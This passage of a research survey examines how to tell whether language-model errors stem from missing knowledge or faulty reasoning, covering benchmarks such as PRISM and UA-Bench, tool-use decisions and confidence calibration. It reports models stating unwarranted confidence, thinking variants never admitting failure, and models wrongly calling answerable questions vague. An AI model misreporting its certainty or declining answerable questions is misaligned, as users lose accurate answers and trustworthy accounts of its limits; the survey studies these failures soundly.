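*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used more natural prompts and reported how many questions fell into each group. On one trivia collection, Llama 3.1 8B got 15,829 questions right all six times and 7,356 wrong all six times. Under the natural prompts, it missed 5.2% of the questions it had always got right, or about 825. Errors from missing knowledge were therefore about nine times as common as errors made despite knowledge. The method leaves out another 816 questions that the model got right only some of the time, which is nearly as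 many as the errors made despite knowledge.

Six wrong answers also don't show that a model never stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their Wikipedia facts to failures of recall. Most facts that such a model seems to lack in a sampling test may be ones it has stored but cannot recall.

*HACK* tested its labels independently using steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. The pattern used here pushes that activity towards what is typical of correct answers. Steering supplies no facts, so it should mainly help when the model has already stored the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13–21% of the errors labelled as made despite knowledge and 5–7% of the others. This difference supports the labels on average, but steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected, so it can't show the cause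 of any particular error.

*HACK* also adds certainty as a second axis. Its authors measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. Combining certainty with knowledge gives four kinds of error:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
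| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Of the errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge, between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Certainty is therefore a poor guide to the cause of an error. A wrong answer, whether confident or hesitant, may concern a fact the model can usually recall.

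Errors despite knowledge should not be counted as reasoning errors. The question about Greenland's animal requires one fact and no reasoning. The model could produce that fact in one setting but not in another, so the error is closer to a failure of recall than to bad arithmetic. An intervention test would also class it as missing knowledge, because telling the model about the polar bear would fix it. Simhi and colleagues therefore separate facts that a model can usually produce from facts it can't, but do not show how often models reason wrongly from facts they have. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar sampling rule to reasoning and attributes a failure to missing knowledge when no sampled continuation succeeds.

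### Separate questions for each kind of error

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to isolate causes through the choice of questions. Their benchmark has 9,448 items in 65 tasks, and they used it to test 24 models. It covers four kinds of failure:

- **Missing knowledge:** the model lacks the information. The items include invented entities, private data and news from after most of the models' training.
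- **Wrong knowledge:** the model has stored something false or out of date. Many items involve common misconceptions, or people and things with the same name.
- **Reasoning error:** the model has the facts but fails to work from them correctly. The items include competition mathematics, programming and drawing conclusions from a passage.
- **Instruction error:** the model breaks an explicit rule about length, format or language.

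Wu and colleagues chose reasoning problems that include their own premises, to avoid testing memory. In the hafnium example, one item would ask for the atomic number, and another would give the number and ask for the sum of the digits of its square. The table shows error rates for some of the models, calculated as 100 minus each model's average percentage score.

| Model | Missing knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
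|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% | 13.8% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 18.0% | 28.3% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 25.5% | 54.5% | 23.4% |

Reasoning had the highest error rate for 23 of the 24 models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the exception. Harder trivia or easier maths problems could have reversed the order, so this result doesn't show that models remember better than they reason. Questions about entities that the researchers had just invented test whether a model recognises that it lacks the information, since no model could have stored facts about them. A model can therefore have a low error rate for missing knowledge while knowing nothing about the subject.

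Some evidence suggests that the categories measure different abilities. Wu and colleagues further trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to school maths problems. Its error rate on the maths items fell from 95% to 89%, but its rate of wrong-knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67%, and of missing-knowledge errors from 12% to 30%. If all the items measured one general ability, the rates should have risen or fallen together. But instruction errors also rose, from 35% to 62%, so the training may have made the model worse at everything except maths.

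The main weakness is that *PRISM* classifies each error by the question it occurs on, not by what caused it. A competition problem states its premises but not the theorem needed to solve it. A model that has never learned the theorem will fail, and *PRISM* will count a reasoning error. Programming items have the same problem if the model doesn't know what a library function does. Across the 24 models, rankings for wrong knowledge and for reasoning were more alike than those for any other pair of categories. That could be because models that know more also reason better, or because the reasoning items depend partly on knowledge. Asking again with the theorem or the function's description supplied would help distinguish these explanations. Without that step, *PRISM* can show which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, but not why it failed on a given item.

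### Working back from disagreement

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the differences may point to what it is missing. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, sampled ten answers per question and measured how widely they spread:

U = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Here P(v) is the share of the ten answers that are v. Ten identical answers score 0. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two answers scores 1, and a wider spread scores higher.

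For questions with a high score, a second model read all ten answers and judged whether the disagreement came from an unclear question, a gap in knowledge or both. If it found a gap, it also named the missing fact. One question was how energy changes form in a battery-powered flashlight. Five answers began with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. The second model concluded that some answers lacked the fact that a battery stores chemical energy.

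Nan and colleagues tested these diagnoses by searching the web for a passage about the missing fact, putting it before the question and sampling ten new answers. On questions where GPT-4o's answers had varied widely, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. The passages helped weaker models much less. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 28% to 35% in physics and from 31% to 36% in chemistry.

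They then looked at 20 questions from each subject by hand. Even with the passage, 12 of the physics answers and 11 of the chemistry answers were still wrong, usually because of faulty logic or mistakes in long calculations. One question asked for the pH of a mixture of an acid and a base, and the diagnosis was that the model lacked knowledge of the calculations such reactions require. But the ten answers went wrong in several ways. Some used the amount of a substance in place of its concentration or the reverse, some had the wrong substance running out first, and others contained arithmetic errors.

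Nan and colleagues still count this as a correctly identified knowledge gap. A simpler explanation is that the second model had no better label. Its options were an unclear question, a knowledge gap or both, and the definition of a knowledge gap included failing to apply information as well as failing to retrieve it, so the model labelled bad arithmetic as a knowledge gap. A method meant to separate the two causes would need a label for faulty reasoning and a second intervention that supplied the reasoning steps.

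The successful repairs also call for some caution, because a passage from the web may contain a worked example along with the missing fact, and so help with reasoning as well as knowledge. The method only examines questions on which a model gives conflicting answers, so it misses any fact that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. The diagnosis also came from an outside reading of a set of answers, which is a different task from a model explaining its own doubt.

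### Knowing two facts but not combining them

Some errors are hard to classify even when the experimenter knows exactly what the model can recall. A model may know that the Eiffel Tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris, yet fail to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The compositionality gap is the share of such questions that a model gets wrong despite getting both single facts right. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues documented this gap in the GPT-3 models in 2022, and newer models show it too.

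*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), from November 2026, gives recent figures for three small models on 20 pairs of facts:

| Model | First fact right | Second fact right | Combined question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The models typically stopped halfway, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example. These models are tiny by current standards, but the much larger ones in Greenblatt's tests also often failed to link two facts without a chain of thought.

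The likely reason is the order in which a transformer processes text. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) summarises evidence that lower layers find the linking item, such as France, and upper layers then use it to look up the answer. A fact that the model can retrieve only in its lower layers may therefore be unavailable by the time it is needed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models found the linking item but often did not use it in their upper layers. In the controlled experiments of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models learned single facts almost perfectly but still performed at chance on questions that combined two or three. Larger models did no better, and the paper attributes the failure to the way facts appear in training rather than to a lack of capacity.

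An intervention test is misleading here. If the experimenter tells the model that the Eiffel Tower is in France, the model will probably answer "Paris", which suggests that it lacked that fact, even though it could have stated the fact if asked. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by first testing each fact separately, but *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that one correct answer is not enough, because a model may produce a fact once and then fail to produce it inside a longer question. The paper's protocol therefore counts a failure to combine facts only after the model has passed two checks on the underlying facts and sub-questions. This stricter standard matters because some of the errors in Greenblatt's tests seem to have been failures of recall.

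If a model passes those checks and still gets the combined question wrong, it made a reasoning error, because it had both facts. The useful remedy is to let the model write "France" before it looks for the capital, as a chain of thought allows, rather than to add a lookup or ask for more careful logic.

### When thinking brings back a fact

If a model corrects its answer when it reasons first, we can't tell what caused the original error either, because reasoning also helps models recall single facts.

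Thinking helps most with facts that are hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63% of the rare ones. Thinking added about 11 percentage points for the popular facts and 20 for the rare ones. Questions that reversed the order in which a fact usually appears were also harder for GPT-5 than direct questions, and thinking improved its answers to them more.

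Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helps most on questions with several steps, as would be expected if it helped mainly by breaking problems into steps. However, only about a tenth of the questions in that comparison were complex. They then collected the facts that appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also got the answer right without reasoning when it was given the other kings from its own list. This result is consistent with either counting to ten or recalling the next name in a familiar series.

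Recalling related facts can also introduce new errors. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each trace. On one set of questions, 41% of traces with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26% of traces containing at least one false fact. On another set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when they compared traces for the same question. A wrong answer may therefore follow logically from a false related fact. Supplying only the requested fact would correct the answer without revealing the false one, so an experimenter who wants to find the true cause has to check every fact in the trace.

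## Whether models can say why they are unsure

Researchers can supply a missing fact or a piece of working and see which one corrects an answer. In ordinary use, a model has to judge without that help whether it needs to look something up, calculate again or ask the user what they meant.

### Three permitted outputs

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues tested this judgement in 18 models. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. The model reasons step by step and then gives one of three outputs:

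- an answer, if it is very confident
- "data uncertain", if the question is so ambiguous or incomplete that no amount of knowledge or reasoning could settle it
- "model uncertain", if the question has one right answer but the model is not confident of finding it without tools

Three of the datasets mainly test knowledge. Two of these contain questions that usually require a web search or a database, but the models had no tools. The third contains questions with no objective answer, such as what people born deaf hear when they think. The other three datasets test reasoning. One contains olympiad maths problems, and two contain simpler maths problems that leave out a condition needed to solve them.

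The right output for an answerable question depends on the model, which should answer if it can solve the problem and otherwise output "model uncertain".

Each label gets an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the label is right when the model uses it) with recall (how often the model uses it when it should). For "model uncertain", let a be the share of failed answerable questions that get the label, and b the share of unanswerable questions that wrongly get it. Then

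precision = a / (a + b), recall = a

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2a / (1 + a + b)

Suppose a model labels 60% of its failures and 10% of the unanswerable questions "model uncertain". If the two sets are weighted equally, its precision is 0.86, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.71. A confident wrong answer also lowers the score, because it reduces recall. The score for "data uncertain" is calculated the same way, with the two sets swapped.

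A high score on one label can be misleading. A model that labeled every question "model uncertain" would score 67% on that label and 0% on the other, while one that picked either label at random with equal probability would score 50% on both.

The table shows F1 scores for "model uncertain" alone.

| Model | Knowledge tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 80.6% |
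| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2% | 8.0% |

Eleven of the 18 models scored higher on reasoning tasks than on knowledge tasks, but this doesn't show that models recognise weak reasoning more easily than missing knowledge. The two groups of tasks use different kinds of unanswerable questions, and it may be easier to tell an olympiad problem from an incomplete school problem than to tell an obscure question from an unanswerable one. Many of the knowledge questions also require combining several facts, so some failures on them may be failures of reasoning.

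More accurate models were not always better at reporting their limits. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of all 18 models in both groups, yet its F1 scores imply that it used "model uncertain" for at most about a quarter of the knowledge questions it failed.

Models confused flaws in a question with limits in their own knowledge or ability, and they did so in both directions. One maths problem compares how fast two people make chocolates but never gives either person's output. Models introduced symbols for the unknown amounts, failed to find their values and concluded that the problem was beyond their ability. Another question asks which phrase an editor removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons one leap day. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable.

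Asking for a reason had little effect on how often models declined to answer. On one of the knowledge datasets, GPT-5 mini and a small Qwen model said "I don't know" about as often as they used the two labels combined. They could therefore be right to decline a question and still give the wrong reason.

### What "model uncertain" leaves out

UA-Bench's label "model uncertain" covers both missing knowledge and weak reasoning. A model that can't decide whether hafnium's atomic number is 72 or 74 should use it, and so should one that knows the number but doubts its multiplication. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can tell a flaw in the question from a limit of its own, but not whether it can tell missing knowledge from weak reasoning.

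Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, come closer to testing that choice. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has three kinds of task, each with easy and hard versions. Some require arithmetic that the model may not do reliably, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions. Others require facts that the model may not have, including facts about invented entities. The rest require following a procedure, such as tracing a program through 20 rounds of a loop. But the model receives a suitable tool for each task and decides only whether to use it, so it never has to choose between looking up a fact and checking a calculation.

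The six models tested, which had between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, made even that simpler decision poorly. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to reason first about whether they needed a tool reduced unnecessary calls, but also necessary ones.

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to list the tools a task would require before starting it. When the task depended entirely on tools, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored 97–98%. When no tool was necessary, as in translation, GPT-5 correctly listed none 94% of the time, GPT-5.5 68% and Gemini 3 Pro 37%. When free to act, GPT-5.5 avoided tools on only 33% of the tasks that didn't need them.

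These scores mostly reflect whether a model can identify what language models in general can do. Every language model needs a tool to get today's weather, but one model may have learned hafnium's atomic number while another has not. A search also doesn't show that a model has detected a gap in its knowledge. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) examined five commercial models and found that their decisions to search depended partly on cues.

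*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents act when they should and decline when they should not. No agent scored 60% when it had to get both decisions right. Missing information was about 1.5 times as hard to detect as a limit on what the tools could do. In UA-Bench, by contrast, models were usually better at recognising flawed questions than their own limits. Agents may recognise their tools' limits more easily than their own because they can read what a tool does but have no such description of their own knowledge.

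### When thinking removes the admission

The largest difference in UA-Bench was between two variants of Qwen3-235B. On reasoning tasks, the non-thinking variant scored 84.8% for "model uncertain" and the thinking variant scored 0.0%, meaning it never used the label on a problem it failed. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 78.9% and 80.0%.

The other Qwen3 models also scored lower on reasoning tasks when thinking, but three of the five scored higher on knowledge tasks.

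| Model | Knowledge, no thinking | Knowledge, thinking | Reasoning, no thinking | Reasoning, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.7% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 19.0% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 35.6% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.2% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.2% | 40.5% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning leads models to treat every problem as solvable. They argue that when such a model fails, it attributes the failure to the question instead of itself. This explanation is a little odd, because a model that treats every problem as solvable might be more likely to give a wrong answer than to call the question flawed. The thinking variant's 68.1% score for "data uncertain" is compatible with either behaviour.

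The rewards used in training offer a simpler explanation. A model rewarded only for correct answers gets no reward for reporting that it is stuck. Ren and colleagues trained the non-thinking Qwen3-4B in the usual way, using only answerable maths problems. On reasoning tasks, its score for "model uncertain" fell from 23.3% to 13.3%, and for "data uncertain" from 68.6% to 21.4%.

Long reasoning may also have an effect of its own. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models unanswerable questions, with and without an instruction to reason first. The instruction made Qwen2.5 14B almost 40 percentage points less likely to recognise that a question had no answer. The model was the same in both conditions, so differences in training can't explain the drop. But some other models hardly changed, and the two weakest showed no decline or even improved.

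There are two other reasons to be cautious about the Qwen comparison. The variants of Qwen3-235B are separately trained releases, so they differ in more than whether they think. Some thinking traces may also have run out of space before the model reached a decision. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B solved only 35.5% of the reasoning problems, against 72.3% for the non-thinking version, which is strange for a model trained to reason.

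Other evidence on the effect of reasoning is mixed. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a test on unanswerable questions, where training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. But GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, had the highest "model uncertain" score on UA-Bench's reasoning tasks. In Li and colleagues' test, thinking also raised the share of tool-free tasks for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly listed no tools, from 29% to 45%.

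A model may also miss a flaw because nobody asked it to look for one. In *Solving versus Verifying*, researchers inserted contradictions into tax cases. A model asked to calculate the tax ignored the contradiction and gave the original answer 63–76% of the time. The same model flagged 75–83% of the contradictions when asked to check the facts instead.

### Training models to name the source

Ren and colleagues tried to improve the use of both labels with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their training set contained only mathematics problems: 2,852 ordinary ones, 554 incomplete ones and 1,594 very hard ones. Another model created the incomplete problems by removing a necessary condition, so the right label was "data uncertain". It made the very hard ones extremely difficult to solve without tools, so the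 right label was "model uncertain".

A right answer or a right label earned 1 point. An unnecessary "model uncertain" earned 0, and any other mistake cost a point. If a model has a probability p of solving an ordinary problem, its expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive when p is above 0.5, so on ordinary problems the model does best by answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and admitting its limits otherwise.

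| Model | Task group | "Model uncertain" F1 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | Knowledge | 7.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | Reasoning | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | Knowledge | 35.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | Reasoning | 18.7% | 60.8% |

The training carried over to factual questions, but the gains were less than half as large as on reasoning tasks. Accuracy rose slightly in every case. The scores for "data uncertain" rose or stayed about the same, so the models had not started calling everything "model uncertain".

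It is less clear what the models learned about themselves. The checks on the very hard problems confirmed that each had a unique answer, but not that the model in training would fail to find it, so the models may partly have learned what a hard maths problem looks like. That wouldn't explain the improvement on factual questions, but a greater readiness to admit failure might. *Solving versus Verifying* also cites research in which reinforcement learning taught models to abstain but worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of data.

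Training a model to tell missing knowledge from faulty reasoning would require problems labelled with those two causes. Tests that supply the fact or the working could provide the labels. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) covers only missing knowledge. Sahoo trained a 14-billion-parameter model to respond to questions beyond its knowledge by naming the concepts it lacked and proposing a search. On 735 new questions, 99.5% of its responses had the required format. When the model answered with retrieved text, its answers overlapped with the reference answers only 3.6% more than the untrained model's did. A well-formed list of missing concepts may still be wrong, and the format cannot express uncertainty about reasoning when the model has the facts.

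A detailed reason is especially useful when several AI agents share a task. *EARS* (2026) describes a system in which a specialised agent that stops work has to tell the coordinating agent why it stopped and what to do next.

### Which scores respond to which source

Researchers can also calculate uncertainty scores from a model's outputs without asking the model for a reason. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) examines how the source of uncertainty affects these scores, using 539 questions written in three versions each. The first version has a single right answer, so any uncertainty should come from missing knowledge. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third omits something essential, for example by asking about a language spoken in "that region" without naming the region.

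The study compared 16 methods on five models, none of them a reasoning model. Each method's score measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the answers it rates most uncertain are discarded. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table gives averages for four of the methods, including semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread.

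| Method | Single right answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Sample agreement | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. When a question has several valid answers, a model looks more uncertain than it is. For example, a model asked to name a desert animal might know eight and give each a probability of 1/8. A model guessing blindly among eight candidates for a question with one right answer would give the same probabilities, and most of the methods can't distinguish the two cases.

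On ambiguous questions, by contrast, models often settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty looked low. They asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of these questions, and GPT-4.1 never did. However, the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and give only the answer, which discouraged them from asking.

Reading a model's answers can reveal more than measuring how much they vary. Nan and colleagues had a second model read ten answers and judge why they disagreed. Clarifying the question reduced the disagreement most where the second model had attributed it to ambiguity. But clarification also reduced disagreement attributed to a knowledge gap, in one case by about half.

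Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tried to give each source its own score. They changed one thing at a time and measured the semantic entropy of the resulting answers:

- for ambiguity, they asked five paraphrases of the question
- for knowledge gaps, they asked five copies of the model, each with a little extra training from a different random start
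- for decoding randomness, the element of chance in how a model picks words, they asked the same question five times

They then checked how well each score predicted wrong answers on trivia questions and school maths problems. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and model | Ambiguity score | Knowledge score | Decoding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
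| Trivia, Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Maths, Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Maths, Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The knowledge score predicted errors no better than guessing on trivia, where missing knowledge should matter most. The five copies probably shared most of the original model's gaps and false beliefs, and so agreed on the same wrong answers. The ambiguity score did predict errors on trivia, but it measures how much a model's answer depends on a question's wording, not whether the question is ambiguous. A paraphrase of a question about "that region" still doesn't name the region. Answers may also vary with wording when the model doesn't know the fact.

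Taparia and colleagues suggest that models often follow wrong reasoning confidently in maths, which would make all three scores poor warnings of error. The maths results are shaky, though, because the researchers marked answers by comparing their text with a reference, which is a poor way to check whether a final number is right.

None of the three scores is specific to faulty reasoning. In newer reasoning models, the length of a response alone also predicts errors fairly well. *U-Space* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.68–0.70 for length on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, and several more elaborate scores did well largely because they tracked length. But a response may be long because the model has trouble recalling a fact or because it has trouble with a calculation.

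## Whether stated confidence falls when the reasoning is wrong

Suppose a model wrongly writes that the square of 72 is 5284, a line or two before its answer. If it could detect such mistakes, it would state lower confidence after that reasoning than after correct reasoning. Low stated confidence would at least warn the reader, whatever the cause of the error.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

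In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know". This is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, judged before it has proposed one. They also asked models for P(True), the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. Models did fairly well at both, and better at P(True) when they first saw many of their own attempts. For the hafnium question, a model might reasonably put P(IK) at 80% because it usually gets such sums right. If it then arrives at 19, P(True) should be close to zero.

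In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic problems, for example as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". The statements were well calibrated, and remained moderately calibrated when the problems differed from those in training.

Without such training, stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that it was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy across ten models and five datasets, and that fine-tuning improved it in all of them. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), cites evidence that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty, even with prompts designed to help.

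*CALIBER*, from Cohere Labs, applies the 2022 distinction to reasoning models. The model states one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The first should reflect how often the model can solve the question, and the second whether this particular answer is right. During training, the model makes N attempts at each maths problem. Let c be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The targets for attempt i are

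before reasoning: t = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

after reasoning: t = c_i

If six of eight attempts are right, the first target is 0.75 for all eight. The second is 1 for the six right attempts and 0 for the other two. Each stated confidence p earns a reward of 1 − (p − t)², and a right answer earns a further point. Suppose the model's answer has a probability a of being right. The expected reward for the confidence stated afterwards is then

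1 − a(1 − p)² − (1 − a)p²

This is highest when p equals a, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Rewarding only right answers doesn't encourage this, because the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward.

The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 new maths problems, using the confidence stated after reasoning.

| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
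|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format only | 76% | 0.208 | 0.64 |
| Right answers | 79% | 0.211 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and confidence afterwards | 79% | 0.092 | 0.75 |
| Right answers and confidence before and afterwards (*CALIBER*) | 78% | 0.028 | 0.81 |

Ordinary training for right answers made the model more accurate, but its confidence no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones. The ECE figures for the trained models are probably slightly too low, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each model to report.

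Results on other subjects are more mixed. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, *CALIBER* cut ECE from 0.419 to 0.093, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The model had become less confident about such questions in general without getting better at telling which of its answers were wrong. A 30-billion-parameter model improved on both measures, with AUROC rising from 0.63 to 0.73.

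A model can get a high AUROC by telling easy questions from hard ones, without detecting mistakes in its reasoning. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while it gets 30% of the hard half right. If it states 90% confidence on every easy question and 30% on every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.81. But its confidence on a given question is the same whether its reasoning is right or wrong.

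A better test is how confidence changes between the two statements. On questions unlike those in training, the smaller *CALIBER* model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when its answer was wrong. Some of that small fall may occur because the reasoning reveals that a question is harder than it looked, even if the model detects no mistake. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of detecting a mistake.

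The two statements cannot reliably distinguish missing knowledge from bad reasoning. A difficult calculation should lower confidence beforehand even when no knowledge is missing, and confidence may fall later because the model discovers while reasoning that it cannot recall a fact. The experiments do support giving the two statements different targets. When the researchers swapped the targets, ECE got worse for both models on all three unfamiliar sets of questions. On trivia, for example, it rose from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger model.

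### Whether longer reasoning inflates confidence

A model that builds a long argument for a wrong answer may become more confident in that answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On the questions that the models got wrong at every level, average confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between the lowest level and the highest. The paper reports this as a rise in expected calibration error (ECE), which equals average confidence when every answer is wrong.

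Across all questions, the effect of more reasoning on calibration depended on whether the reasoning helped. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by much more. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning often fails to help with missing facts.

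In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue more generally that longer reasoning causes overconfidence, but their evidence is weak. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions with four prompts, which ranged from asking for no reasoning to asking for a thorough check of several approaches. Only 42% of the replies in the study had a usable answer and confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.044 with no reasoning to 0.104 with brief reasoning, then fell to 0.050 and 0.015 with the two prompts that asked for more, so calibration was best with the most reasoning.

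These ECE figures are also inconsistent with the paper's other figures. At the heaviest level of reasoning, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.245. ECE can't be smaller than that overall gap, because it adds up the size of the gap in each bin, while in the overall average, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. If the overall gaps are correct, accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so the model was almost certain throughout and reasoning helped mainly by making it right more often.

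*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) cites Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning with "slow-thinking" behaviour improved the calibration of the confidence that text-only models reported. This finding and Mei and colleagues' result for persistent errors can both be true of the same model, although they seem to conflict.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions after brief reasoning, gets 60 right and states 90% confidence every time. After long reasoning, it gets 75 right and states 93%. It missed the remaining 25 questions both times.

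| | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on all 100 questions | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ECE on the 25 always missed | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AUROC on all 100 questions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reasoning appears to improve calibration across all the questions, but it also appears to make the model more confident in its persistent errors. AUROC shows that the confidence was useless for finding errors in both conditions. The effect on calibration also depends on the task. If these had been obscure factual questions and accuracy had stayed at 60%, ECE on the full set would have risen as well, from 0.30 to 0.33.

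Mei and colleagues' results look much like this example. For three of the four models they tested, accuracy and ECE had a nearly perfect negative correlation across datasets, as one would expect from models that state high confidence whatever the question. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, so its confidence seems to have adjusted more to difficulty. The researchers also gave each reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

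### Commitment to an answer

If stated confidence follows correctness so loosely, it may be measuring something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that it mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. The experiment has two stages, modelled on studies of confidence in rodents and primates:

1. The model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence. Nothing at this stage mentions a later decision.
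2. The model sees its answer, along with the trace if it is a reasoning model. It decides whether to send the answer to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know" instead.

Kumaran then measured how well the first-stage confidence predicted two things, whether the answer was correct and whether the model would send it. The difference between the two AUROCs is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC(decision) − AUROC(correctness)

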